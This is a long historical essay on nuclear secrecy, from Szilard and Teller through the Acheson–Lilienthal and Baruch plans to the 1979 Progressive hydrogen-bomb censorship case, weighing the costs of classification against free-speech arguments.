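### Szilard and Teller

Two of the physicists who had pressed Fermi for secrecy in March 1939 later opposed it. In autumn 1945 Szilard lobbied in Washington against a bill that would have left atomic research under military control. His position had changed less than this suggests, because his 1939 scheme would have let friendly laboratories go on sharing results, whereas the army's rules kept American physicists from learning about each other's work. Germany had also surrendered, which removed his original reason for secrecy. The physicists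 won civilian control, but according to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the resulting Act came to resemble the bill they had fought.

Edward Teller's change of mind is more surprising, since he had led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb and wanted the United States to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In May 1963, he told a student audience that the country should "unilaterally abandon secrecy" about technical data, according to The Harvard Crimson. He thought the Russians probably already knew all the American secrets, including those Americans would discover in the next few years. NZPA-Reuter's *Plea for end to nuclear secrets* reports that he repeated the call in London in 1972.

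Teller's reasons were mostly practical. In *Kicking the Secrecy Habit*, published in The New York Times, he argued that isolated laboratories struggle to make breakthroughs that others may have made already, and he expected Soviet scientists to try to reciprocate if Americans became more open first. He always made an exception for operational information, such as where the weapons were. By 1989, in *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*, he was asking for less secrecy and a time limit on what remained. Reason's *The Secrecy Charade* similarly argued in the 1980s for "better protection of far less classified information".

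Teller was thinking about one rival, the Soviet Union, which had first-rate physicists and spies. If it had every secret, keeping the secrets slowed only Americans and their allies. But a smaller country might have had neither the physicists nor the spies, and the technical data he wanted to release would have helped it far more than the Soviet Union. His argument is therefore strongest for subjects that only a superpower could use, and weakest for cheap ways of making bomb material.

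### Secrets kept from Congress

Secrecy also makes it harder to hold a government to account. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes a May 1951 meeting of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised nuclear weapons. The committee had asked the Department of Defense for the numbers, kinds and locations of the country's bombs, which the law entitled it to know. George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, refused, saying that disclosure would endanger a nation at war. Without this information, the committee could hardly judge whether the country had too few bombs or too many, or whether the money it approved for them was well spent.

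Marshall had a point, since even Teller wanted to protect operational facts like the size and location of a stockpile, and the members themselves were complaining that only one policeman guarded the vault where they kept their secrets. But a few more guards could solve that problem, and it did not justify keeping the figures from the people whose job was to check the department's decisions.

Defenders of classification can answer that cleared legislators should see what the public cannot, but this works only if officials cooperate, which they did not do in 1951, and if someone outside the agency knows what to ask for. According to the same review, the Atomic Energy Commission suppressed documents about doctors who had injected terminally ill patients with plutonium, and played down radiation's harm to Pacific islanders and to Native Americans in the Southwest. None of this information would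 have helped anyone build a bomb. Much of it came out only in the 1990s, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary opened the files.

Secrecy also harms public debate, because people cannot tell how much is being withheld. Wellerstein shows that when scientists discussed the hydrogen bomb in general terms and explained that secrecy stopped them from saying more, they encouraged a belief that there was one great secret behind it. They did so long before anyone had found a workable design.

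### The cost of secret patents

Most claims about how secrecy harms research rest on anecdotes. The best statistical evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 patent applications into secrecy, roughly one in 25 of those filed. The inventors could not publish, sell or license their inventions without permission, and they could not appeal. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945. Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this release to measure the effects of secrecy. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. He compared these with other patents of the same type and year, including some 13,000 that officials had reviewed and left public. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

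Gross found that firms were less likely to keep patenting in fields where they had received secrecy orders. In 1946–50, a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there than a firm with almost none secret, after allowing for their prewar records. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. In 1946–50, it was 40 points for firms without contracts from the main wartime research agency and 67 points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940. Firms with such contracts showed no clear effect, perhaps because the government remained a customer for their inventions.

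He then looked at whether later inventors built on the secret work. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only months. Among patents that did not come from government contractors, secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, relative to comparable public patents, though there was no clear difference across all patents. Most of the lost inventions were ones that others would have made three or four years after the original, and the loss faded after that. Products based on the secret patents also appeared later. About 10% of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946, a difference that had disappeared by 1949.

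The orders did keep the inventions from the public. Gross tracked 1,143 new words from patent titles in other patents and in books. Words from secret patents became more common than the rest only from 1945, when the orders ended. This evidence cannot show whether foreign spies learned about the inventions.

The procedure for issuing the orders favoured secrecy. Any one of four agencies could seal an application, but all four had to agree to lift an order. An official at the time also described a "natural tendency" to play safe. Letting any one agency seal an application created the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each of four reviewers independently mistook a harmless invention for a dangerous one 10% of the time, together they would seal 34% of the harmless ones. In practice reviewers often deferred to each other, which would have lowered the figure.

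Gross's results do not prove that the country invented less. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, and the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. His evidence also covers only orders that lasted a few years at most. Nuclear secrecy has lasted for decades, and it probably most harmed firms without a government customer, which also suffered most in his data.

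### Gas centrifuges

The gas centrifuge is a good test of classification because it can produce bomb material. It spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving more uranium-235 at the centre. A centrifuge plant is smaller and uses far less electricity than the diffusion plants that the United States built during the war, so it is easier to hide.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, developed an efficient centrifuge while a captive in the Soviet Union. After his release he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia, and in 1960 he described it in an unclassified report. The American government then classified further work and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. Quist reports that the Atomic Energy Commission, which had permitted four companies to do private centrifuge research in the United States, asked them to stop in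 the mid-to-late 1960s. They complied, and nobody knows what their research would have achieved.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later developed centrifuges together for civil nuclear fuel. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor, took the designs home. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for bombs, and Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

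Classification therefore did little to delay Pakistan, which got the designs soon after it began to want them. It may have done more to delay countries that had no one like Khan. Libya had to buy its designs secretly from his network, but might have found them in a library if they had been public, and some governments may never have tried. The case also shows that it is hard to keep a secret that an industry uses every day, because every plant needs engineers and suppliers who know part of it. To use Khan's designs, Pakistan still needed special steel, precision parts and electrical equipment, many of which it bought openly from European companies.

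## Refusing to build a weapon, and controlling materials instead of knowledge

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Keeping the idea secret could not settle the matter, because Soviet physicists could think of it themselves. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a rapid programme. The Commission consulted its nine scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October, and none would endorse the programme. Most wanted the United States to forgo the weapon, although they thought it could probably be built.

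The General Advisory Committee (1949) described a bomb that physicists called the Super. A fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. The reaction would almost certainly need some tritium, an even heavier form that ignites more easily. Deuterium is cheap and designers could keep adding it, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limited its power.

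The committee's majority expected 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs, but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. Blast spreads through a volume, so the radius of destruction grows roughly as the cube root of the energy E, and the area A grows as the square of the radius:

A ∝ E^(2/3)

A thousandfold increase in a bomb's energy gives a hundredfold increase in the area it destroys. The committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy a square mile more cheaply than ordinary bombs. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years.

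### The reasons for refusing

In the same report, the committee asked for studies of how to make more fissile material, for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and for fission bombs boosted with tritium, so it was not proposing disarmament.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. They argued that anyone who used it would be deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped that an American refusal would set an example and put some limits on "the totality of war". They also thought the country could safely refuse. If the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, reprisals with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective".

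Fermi and Rabi, who had disagreed in 1939 over the risk of a chain reaction, wrote a separate opinion. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it.

Other countries could have checked this pledge without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union. The committee believed that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect preparations advanced enough for a test. American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive debris. But a test comes near the end of a programme, so a state could secretly do all the earlier work and then break the pledge with a lead of several years.

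Refusing to build the Super could set an example only if other governments knew of the refusal, so the committee recommended declassifying enough about the weapon for a public statement. The statement could name deuterium as the main source of energy but would leave out tritium and the method of ignition.

### The decision to build

Supporters of the Super thought the committee had misjudged the Soviet Union. Strauss told Truman in November that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up a weapon on moral grounds, and that the United States had to be as well armed as any possible enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon, and that other countries might see a public renunciation as weakness. Teller, who had been interested in the Super since 1942, argued that scientists should find out what was possible and leave the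 decision about using it to the public and its representatives. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

Evidence from the Soviet side has since weakened the argument that the United States should have set an example by not building thermonuclear weapons. Soviet physicists reported to their government on the idea of such a weapon in December 1945 and began calculations in 1946, and a second group, which included Andrei Sakharov, joined them in 1948. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity. Still, the Soviet government ordered a thermonuclear device built in late February 1950, less than a month after Truman's announcement. An American refusal would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it might have slowed it.

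The claim that fission bombs were enough has held up better. In November 1952 the United States tested a fission bomb with the force of about 500,000 tons of TNT. The first Soviet device to burn fusion fuel, tested in August 1953, was slightly weaker. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 1955, three years after the American one. The United States could therefore probably have waited for a Soviet test without falling dangerously behind. But nobody in Washington could be sure of that in January 1950, and the committee had badly underestimated the Soviet programme when it doubted that a Soviet Super would appear within a decade.

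The design under discussion in 1949 never worked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one in 1951, which was later at issue in the 1979 court case over a magazine article. The committee was thus asking the government to refuse when refusing was easiest, before anyone had a working design or an industry to protect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that several scientists faced hearings and investigations because they had objected to thermonuclear weapons. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the Super.

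### Why inspectors would not be enough

A country that refuses to build a weapon can always decide to build it later. In 1946 Oppenheimer helped write a plan that would have made this much harder by taking uranium out of national control. The State Department had appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, and their proposal became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

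In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and enforced by inspectors would fail if nations kept their own uranium mines and reactors. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended to do with the plutonium.

The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, since nobody can look for a factory "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard". A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check the movements of scientists and probably students, and few able people would want such a job. Mutual suspicion, which also worried Bohr, would tempt each country to cheat first.

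Barnard and colleagues did not think banning research would solve the problem, and wrote that any attempt to confine the inquiring mind was "doomed to failure". But every known route to a bomb needed uranium, and they built on that fact. They noted that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could soon come from clay or iron. Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass and metal would pose this problem.

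### International ownership and warning time

Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It alone could do research on atomic explosives. With a licence from the Authority, nations and companies could do all other nuclear research, use radioactive materials in medicine, and run reactors that posed little danger.

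This would have made the inspectors' job much simpler. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, so inspectors would no longer have to judge what a mine was for. The Authority's own geologists and engineers would also be working at the forefront of their field, and could notice new methods that a police force would miss.

The plan was meant to give other countries time to respond to a violation. If a state needs time T to get from its first forbidden step to a usable bomb, and the others notice after time d, they have T − d left to act. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state which seized the fuel of one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. If the others noticed within three months, they would have at least 21 months to act. The plan was meant to shorten d through ownership by the Authority and to lengthen T by keeping stocks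 small and hard to use in weapons.

A state might still seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and the Authority could not defend them against an army. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stocks among countries, so that if one state seized its plants, others could start making bombs too. The threat of an arms race would deter a seizure. The plan was supposed to prevent such a race, but if one began, it would at least start from a rough balance.

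The plan also relied on "denaturing", or mixing bomb material with another isotope to make it useless in weapons but still usable as fuel. Groves and several scientists soon criticised it, and Zaidi and Dafoe call it misguided. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, since fuel with a low share of uranium-235 needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, but it doesn't work for plutonium, because a mixture of plutonium isotopes can still explode. T would therefore have been shorter for a plutonium reactor than the consultants hoped.

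The United States would have had to give up its secrets in stages. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, thought the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. In return, the consultants expected a world with no secrets about atomic energy, which they called "the firmest basis of security".

### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the plan's international authority but changed much of the rest. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's atomic energy commission that its members had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan.

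| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | The Authority owns and runs it | Largely left to private industry | Stays in national hands |
| Violations | Early warning, so that other states can respond | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes its own violators |
| Security Council veto | Not settled | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
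| American bombs | Given up late, on a date to be negotiated | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch insisted on abolishing the veto, though Zaidi and Dafoe think this would have had little strategic value. If a state broke the treaty, the others could act, and even go to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. The order in which the two sides made concessions mattered more. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium resources and the progress of its research, both unknown to the Americans. Baruch wanted the Soviets to disclose both before the United States gave up anything important.

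In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Talks continued, and according to United Nations records, the commission's six permanent members approved another interim report on 24 October 1949, five days before Oppenheimer's committee met about the Super. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) was still urging Washington to stop offering its proposals on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

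### Secrecy and the failure of the plan

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy made the American debate much worse. Groves controlled most of the information about the bomb and could dismiss his critics as uninformed. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. Bush and Conant had correctly estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, but security rules kept them and Szilard from pressing the point.

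Groves based his confidence partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. By December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's output. This attempt to control materials without a treaty failed because the Soviet Union mined uranium in Eastern Europe and poorer ores at home. Since the effort was secret, few people could question the forecast that depended on it.

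Even the armed forces lacked basic facts. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Officials therefore didn't know how small the stockpile was, or how soon the American monopoly would end, when they were considering whether to give that monopoly up.

But better information would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Stalin was committed to his own bomb from August 1945 and regarded foreign inspectors as a threat. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American officials also wanted to keep theirs, to offset the Soviet Union's larger army. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb, a problem no negotiator could easily remove. Zaidi and Dafoe rely mainly on American sources, so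 their account of how secrecy distorted decisions in Washington is better supported than their account of Moscow.

### What later controls kept

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, kept international controls focused on fissile material. Inspectors measure and account for uranium and plutonium, and they still aim to detect losses early enough to give warning. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Supplier countries also restrict exports of nuclear equipment.

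But governments did not accept international ownership. States that join the treaty may run their own enrichment plants and reactors under inspection, much like the system that Barnard and colleagues had said offered no prospect of security. Some of the group's fears came true. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them, so the group was too pessimistic about inspection.

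They may have underestimated how much an agreement depends on whether states want one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. In 1946 Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty also favours the states that already had weapons, but by then the Soviet Union was one of them.

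### What the alternatives demand

A group can keep a secret without its rivals' cooperation, but a government that gives up a weapon has to tell its rivals and be willing to go without the weapon even if they build it. It therefore needs either a way to detect what they are doing or, as the committee's majority believed in 1949, other weapons that are good enough.

Controlling materials requires an ingredient that is scarce and hard to replace, such as uranium for nuclear weapons or, some people hope, advanced chips for AI. It also requires governments to admit foreigners to their mines and plants, and to share knowledge they would rather keep to themselves. In 1946 the United States would have had to teach an international staff how to process uranium before they could recognise a secret plant in the Soviet Union.

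## The free-speech case against censoring science

Bohr and Teller opposed secrecy because they thought it did more harm than good. Civil libertarians object that a government has no right to silence private citizens who have worked something out for themselves, even if their silence would be useful. This objection carries particular weight in the United States, where the First Amendment forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press".

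Opponents of censorship argue that scientific publication is speech, which a government may almost never block in advance. They also argue that officials who ask for an exception tend to overestimate the danger and hide their own mistakes, that much of what these officials call secret is already public, and that citizens need technical facts to judge policy. In 1979 a small political magazine tested these claims in court when the government sued to stop its article on the hydrogen bomb. Cryptographers fought a longer dispute over their research, from 1977 to 2000.

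### Publishing results and doing experiments

The main theories of free speech protect some scientific publications better than others. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong. But a weapon design is dangerous only if it works, so a censor who suppresses it as dangerous is not assuming that the author is wrong. Mill's argument applies better to the censor's claim that publication would cause harm, which outsiders cannot check without seeing the design.

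The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn argued that self-government requires free speech, because voters must be able to hear whatever bears on their decisions. His theory clearly protects an article on fallout or the cost of a reactor, but less clearly instructions for making a weapon. Thomas Scanlon argued in 1972 that a state may not suppress speech for fear that it will persuade people, since adults must judge arguments for themselves. But he would let the state stop an inventor from handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe gives people the means to do harm and no new reason to do it.

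American law has not settled how much free-speech protection a technical paper gets. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a work with serious scientific value is not obscene, which implies that science deserves protection. But the law professor James Weinstein, in *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science*, finds little judicial authority on the right to communicate research results. He adds that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether there is a right to do research.

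The freedom to do research is probably weaker than the freedom to publish it. A law that requires a sealed laboratory for a deadly virus is meant to contain the virus, regardless of what anyone writes about it. Another legal scholar, Barry McDonald, argues that the freedoms of speech and press cover expression during research but do not directly cover conduct that expresses nothing, such as many ordinary experiments. On that view, a government in 1939 could have refused Szilard his gram of radium far more easily than it could have stopped his paper.

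A state that cannot censor a result under the First Amendment could get around this by forbidding the experiment that would produce it. Ram (2017), in *Science as Speech*, calls such bans de facto censorship and argues that courts should examine them whenever the government's aim is to suppress knowledge. A legislature that bans an experiment because a virus might escape is regulating a physical hazard, but if its reason is that someone might learn from the results, it is suppressing knowledge. This distinction is hard to apply because legislators often have both reasons and can choose which to put in the statute. The American funding pause of 2014 raised this problem less sharply, because a government has more freedom to withhold its money than to forbid research that others pay for.

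### Why courts distrust censorship in advance

Courts are more hostile to prior restraint than to punishment after publication. A censor has to persuade only an official or a judge, while a prosecutor has to prove a crime to a jury. The public can also read a published article and judge the prosecution for itself, which it can't do if the article is suppressed. Someone who defies an injunction can usually be jailed for contempt, even if a higher court later finds the injunction unconstitutional.

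In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order against a scandal-mongering newspaper, but said that in wartime a government might stop the press from reporting when troopships sail or where soldiers are. Forty years later, the Court ruled six to three against the government when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by one other justice, wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

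The preference for punishing speech after publication makes less sense for a dangerous design than for a libel. A newspaper that libels someone can pay damages and print a correction, but jailing someone for publishing a bomb design does not make the design secret again. If a technical publication is ever dangerous enough to suppress, the state has to stop it before it appears. This is the best reason for keeping the exception in *Near*, though it applies only when the state has correctly identified the danger.

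### Whether to trust the officials

Civil libertarians doubt that officials will identify dangerous research correctly, since officials risk more by releasing a document than by withholding it. Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

In October 1978, Ronald Dellums, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, asked the Department of Energy to explain publicly why it expected a shortage of plutonium. He asked whether new weapons were causing it and why the department was considering rebuilding old plants at great expense. As Knoll, Morland and colleagues (1979) recount in *The Progressive*, the department replied three weeks later that it could not answer most of the questions in public, and that the list of questions was itself secret. Dellums could have seen the answers privately, but could not then have used them in public debate.

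The Federation of American Scientists gives a later example in *Controls on Unclassified Info Invoked to Evade FOIA*. After a federal court ordered the department to release records about a test reactor in Idaho, officials relabelled parts of them as controlled nuclear information, which the Atomic Energy Act protects. They admitted they had never treated the records that way before. This looks like an attempt to evade the court's order, although it does not prove that the records were harmless.

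Such examples show that officials abuse secrecy, but not how often. When officials correctly suppress a dangerous document, outsiders may never hear of it, so the known cases overrepresent failure. Free-speech protection can also cover Dellums's questions without covering bomb designs. Voters deciding whether to pay for more plutonium need to know how much the new weapons use, what it costs and how the plants will affect their surroundings. They need to know how to build the weapons only if they have no other way to check what the government tells them.

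### How Morland assembled the article

Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot, had studied economics and taken only a few science courses. He wanted the United States to give up nuclear weapons. Morland (2005) recalls that he began looking for the secret of the hydrogen bomb because he wanted a model to show at his lectures.

In January 1978 Morland asked an audience at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the secret. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a factory made bomb components, gave him a partly correct answer. He then compared drawings in two encyclopedias, one of which accompanied an article by Teller, and interviewed physicists. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, gave him $500 for travel, and he took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the parts. That November he showed the drawing from Teller's article to a veteran of the wartime project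 at Los Alamos and asked him for more detail. The man's reply helped Morland understand how the rest of what he had learned fit together.

This information was "already public" in the sense that a determined investigator could find it, but few people could have told which facts mattered. Morland had no security clearance and saw no classified document, but he had help from people who knew more than the encyclopedias contained. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had for years challenged his graduate students to work out the secret, and none had succeeded.

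An editor at the magazine sent the drawings to Rathjens for comment, and Rathjens passed them to Washington. On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the whole article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials said much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Morland, who had hoped for a test case, became a defendant along with the editors.

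### Public facts and secret combinations

Because the government relied on the born-secret rule, it did not have to show that there had been a leak, as James Goodale noted in *'Born Classified'* (1979). Five years earlier, as an executive of *The New York Times*, Goodale had told Congress that he had no difficulty with protecting the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein quotes this testimony in *From classified to commonplace* as evidence that even the mainstream press then considered the design off-limits.

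In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), government lawyers also argued that public facts can become secret when someone puts them together. Robert Warren, the federal judge, summarised their claim as being that the government could censor information from the public domain if, once collected and combined, it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

This argument has some merit, because a good selection of public facts can be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Warren made a similar point using the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few people could have done that calculation, even though anyone could have bought the magazine.

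Scientists and journalists do much of their work by combining public facts. But under the government's theory, an author using only library books could commit an offence at some unmarked point while working toward a conclusion. Only an official who already knew the secret could identify that point, and the official could not explain the answer without revealing the secret.

Warren did not have to rely on this theory alone, because he also found that the article contained unpublished ideas vital to the bomb. In June the defendants asked the Wisconsin district court to lift the injunction. They showed that the government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which had stood on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that officials called the essential secret. Warren ruled that month that the mistake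 had not put the reports in the public domain. He relied on an earlier case in which judges had held that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure.

That rule fits rumours, since a foreign government cannot tell which rumour is true until an official confirms it. It fits these reports badly, because they were official documents, which a foreign agent would have had reason to trust. Warren admitted that he could not tell whether any foreign agent had found them. His argument was stronger for the newspaper and magazine articles the defendants cited, which mentioned some of the concepts in passing but did not make clear which ones mattered.

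### Warren's argument from unequal stakes

Warren granted an injunction on 26 March 1979 and acknowledged that it was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind in American history. He did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, because building one would still take a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation develop the bomb faster by steering it away from some approaches that would fail. As an example, he cited French fission researchers in the 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, an error that nobody noticed for about a year.

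He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and whose publication mainly risked embarrassment, from technical data that a specific statute protected. He also saw no plausible reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The judge's main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly infringed the magazine's rights, but nobody could undo a thermonuclear war, which he might help to cause if he wrongly ruled against the government. He reasoned that people must be alive to enjoy free speech, so he ruled against the magazine.

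A general rule that lets censors weigh publication against the worst imaginable outcome would justify far too much censorship. If that outcome is bad enough, they never have to show that it is likely. Suppose an article has a one in a million chance of leading to a war that would kill a billion people. The expected loss is a thousand lives, which seems to outweigh almost any magazine's interest in publishing. But nobody can measure a chance that small, and a censor could make a similar guess about a textbook on reactor physics or an editorial urging the president to threaten Moscow.

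The Supreme Court had already used a version of this reasoning in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. It asked whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified restricting their speech. Because the evil was a violent revolution, a small probability was enough. In 1969 the Court adopted a much stricter test, under which a state may punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to bring about lawless action that is both imminent and likely.

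Warren's argument also assumes that only publication can lead to deaths. Morland and his editors believed that secrecy made nuclear war more likely, because it stopped citizens from questioning the arms race. If secrecy raises the chance of war by one in a million, it carries the same thousand expected deaths as publication, and the disparity disappears. Warren could reasonably have doubted that the article would change nuclear policy, but then he would have been comparing probabilities, which his argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

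Without the requirement that harm be direct and immediate, this kind of reasoning could justify every restriction. Warren said the government had met that requirement, and compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime. The comparison is weak because an enemy can sink a troopship within days of learning when it sails, while a country that read Morland's article would still have needed fission bombs, factories and a series of tests. Publication cannot be undone, which does justify a short delay while a judge finds out what a document contains. Warren's first order, which was meant to last about a week, is easier to defend than an injunction that lasted six months.

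### What the article would have added

Weapons scientists disagreed about how much the article would help another country. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, supported the government. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, thought Bethe had not seen all the evidence and wrote to him. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains their letters.

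Kidder's best evidence came from research on fusion power. In 1976 a Soviet physicist, Leonid Rudakov, openly described to American scientists a principle that the United States still classified. After he left, Washington telephoned the laboratories and told them to keep quiet about it. German and Japanese researchers understood the principle by 1977, and a classification officer at Livermore had warned Washington that it was spreading. Kidder argued that any government serious about a hydrogen bomb would have a competent team search the fusion literature, and that such a team could not miss the secret. He added that if the secret was as vital as cabinet members had sworn, nobody could assume that foreign governments would look for it carelessly.

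Bethe replied that France, which had excellent physicists and strongly wanted the weapon, had taken ten years to get from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb. The gap was actually eight years, from 1960 to 1968, which is still a long time. He worried most about countries like South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not find the main idea on their own, and he wanted to keep secrecy as one layer of "defense in depth". Kidder answered that the French delay might have had other causes, and that France had not had access to Rudakov's disclosure. In his last note, Bethe accepted Kidder's points about two of the published sources but still disagreed about France.

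Kidder was more accurate than Bethe about what was available, but Bethe was right that available ideas can go unnoticed for years. Later history suggests that lack of the secret was not what kept countries from building hydrogen bombs. According to Wellerstein, no country acquired its first hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, nearly two decades after publication.

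### How the case collapsed

The lawsuit drew attention to the information it was meant to protect. Government experts confirmed in sworn statements that Morland had found something important, which a foreign reader could not otherwise have known. Amateur researchers began competing to show that the secret was public. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent Senator John Glenn a letter listing published sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it.

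Then Chuck Hansen, one of the amateurs, described his own version of the design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and circulated copies. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, from printing it. The next day a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, the *Press Connection*, published the letter in full. On 17 September the government gave up both cases, and on 28 September the appeals court lifted Warren's injunction. By then the magazine had been under court order for more than six months. A judge can restrain a known publisher, but to keep the letter out of print the government had to stop every newspaper that might receive it.

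*The Progressive* published the article unchanged in November and printed a page of corrections a month later. Morland had got several technical points wrong, including some the government had fought to suppress. Court documents had helped him find his mistakes, so Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, could fairly say that the attempt at censorship had revealed more than the article did.

Knoll also wrote that the editors had known they would win, because thousands of people already knew the supposed secrets and the government could not prove immediate harm. He rejected mediation, which Warren had favoured, arguing that the Bill of Rights does not provide for it. His charge that the government hid weaknesses in its case has some support. Officials censored the court papers, the defendants could not read all of their own lawyers' arguments, and Bethe had sworn his statement before he saw the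 Livermore warning. By the time of the appeal, according to Knoll and colleagues, the government was arguing that "technical" information was not protected speech. If judges had accepted this, officials could have suppressed the details of a nuclear accident.

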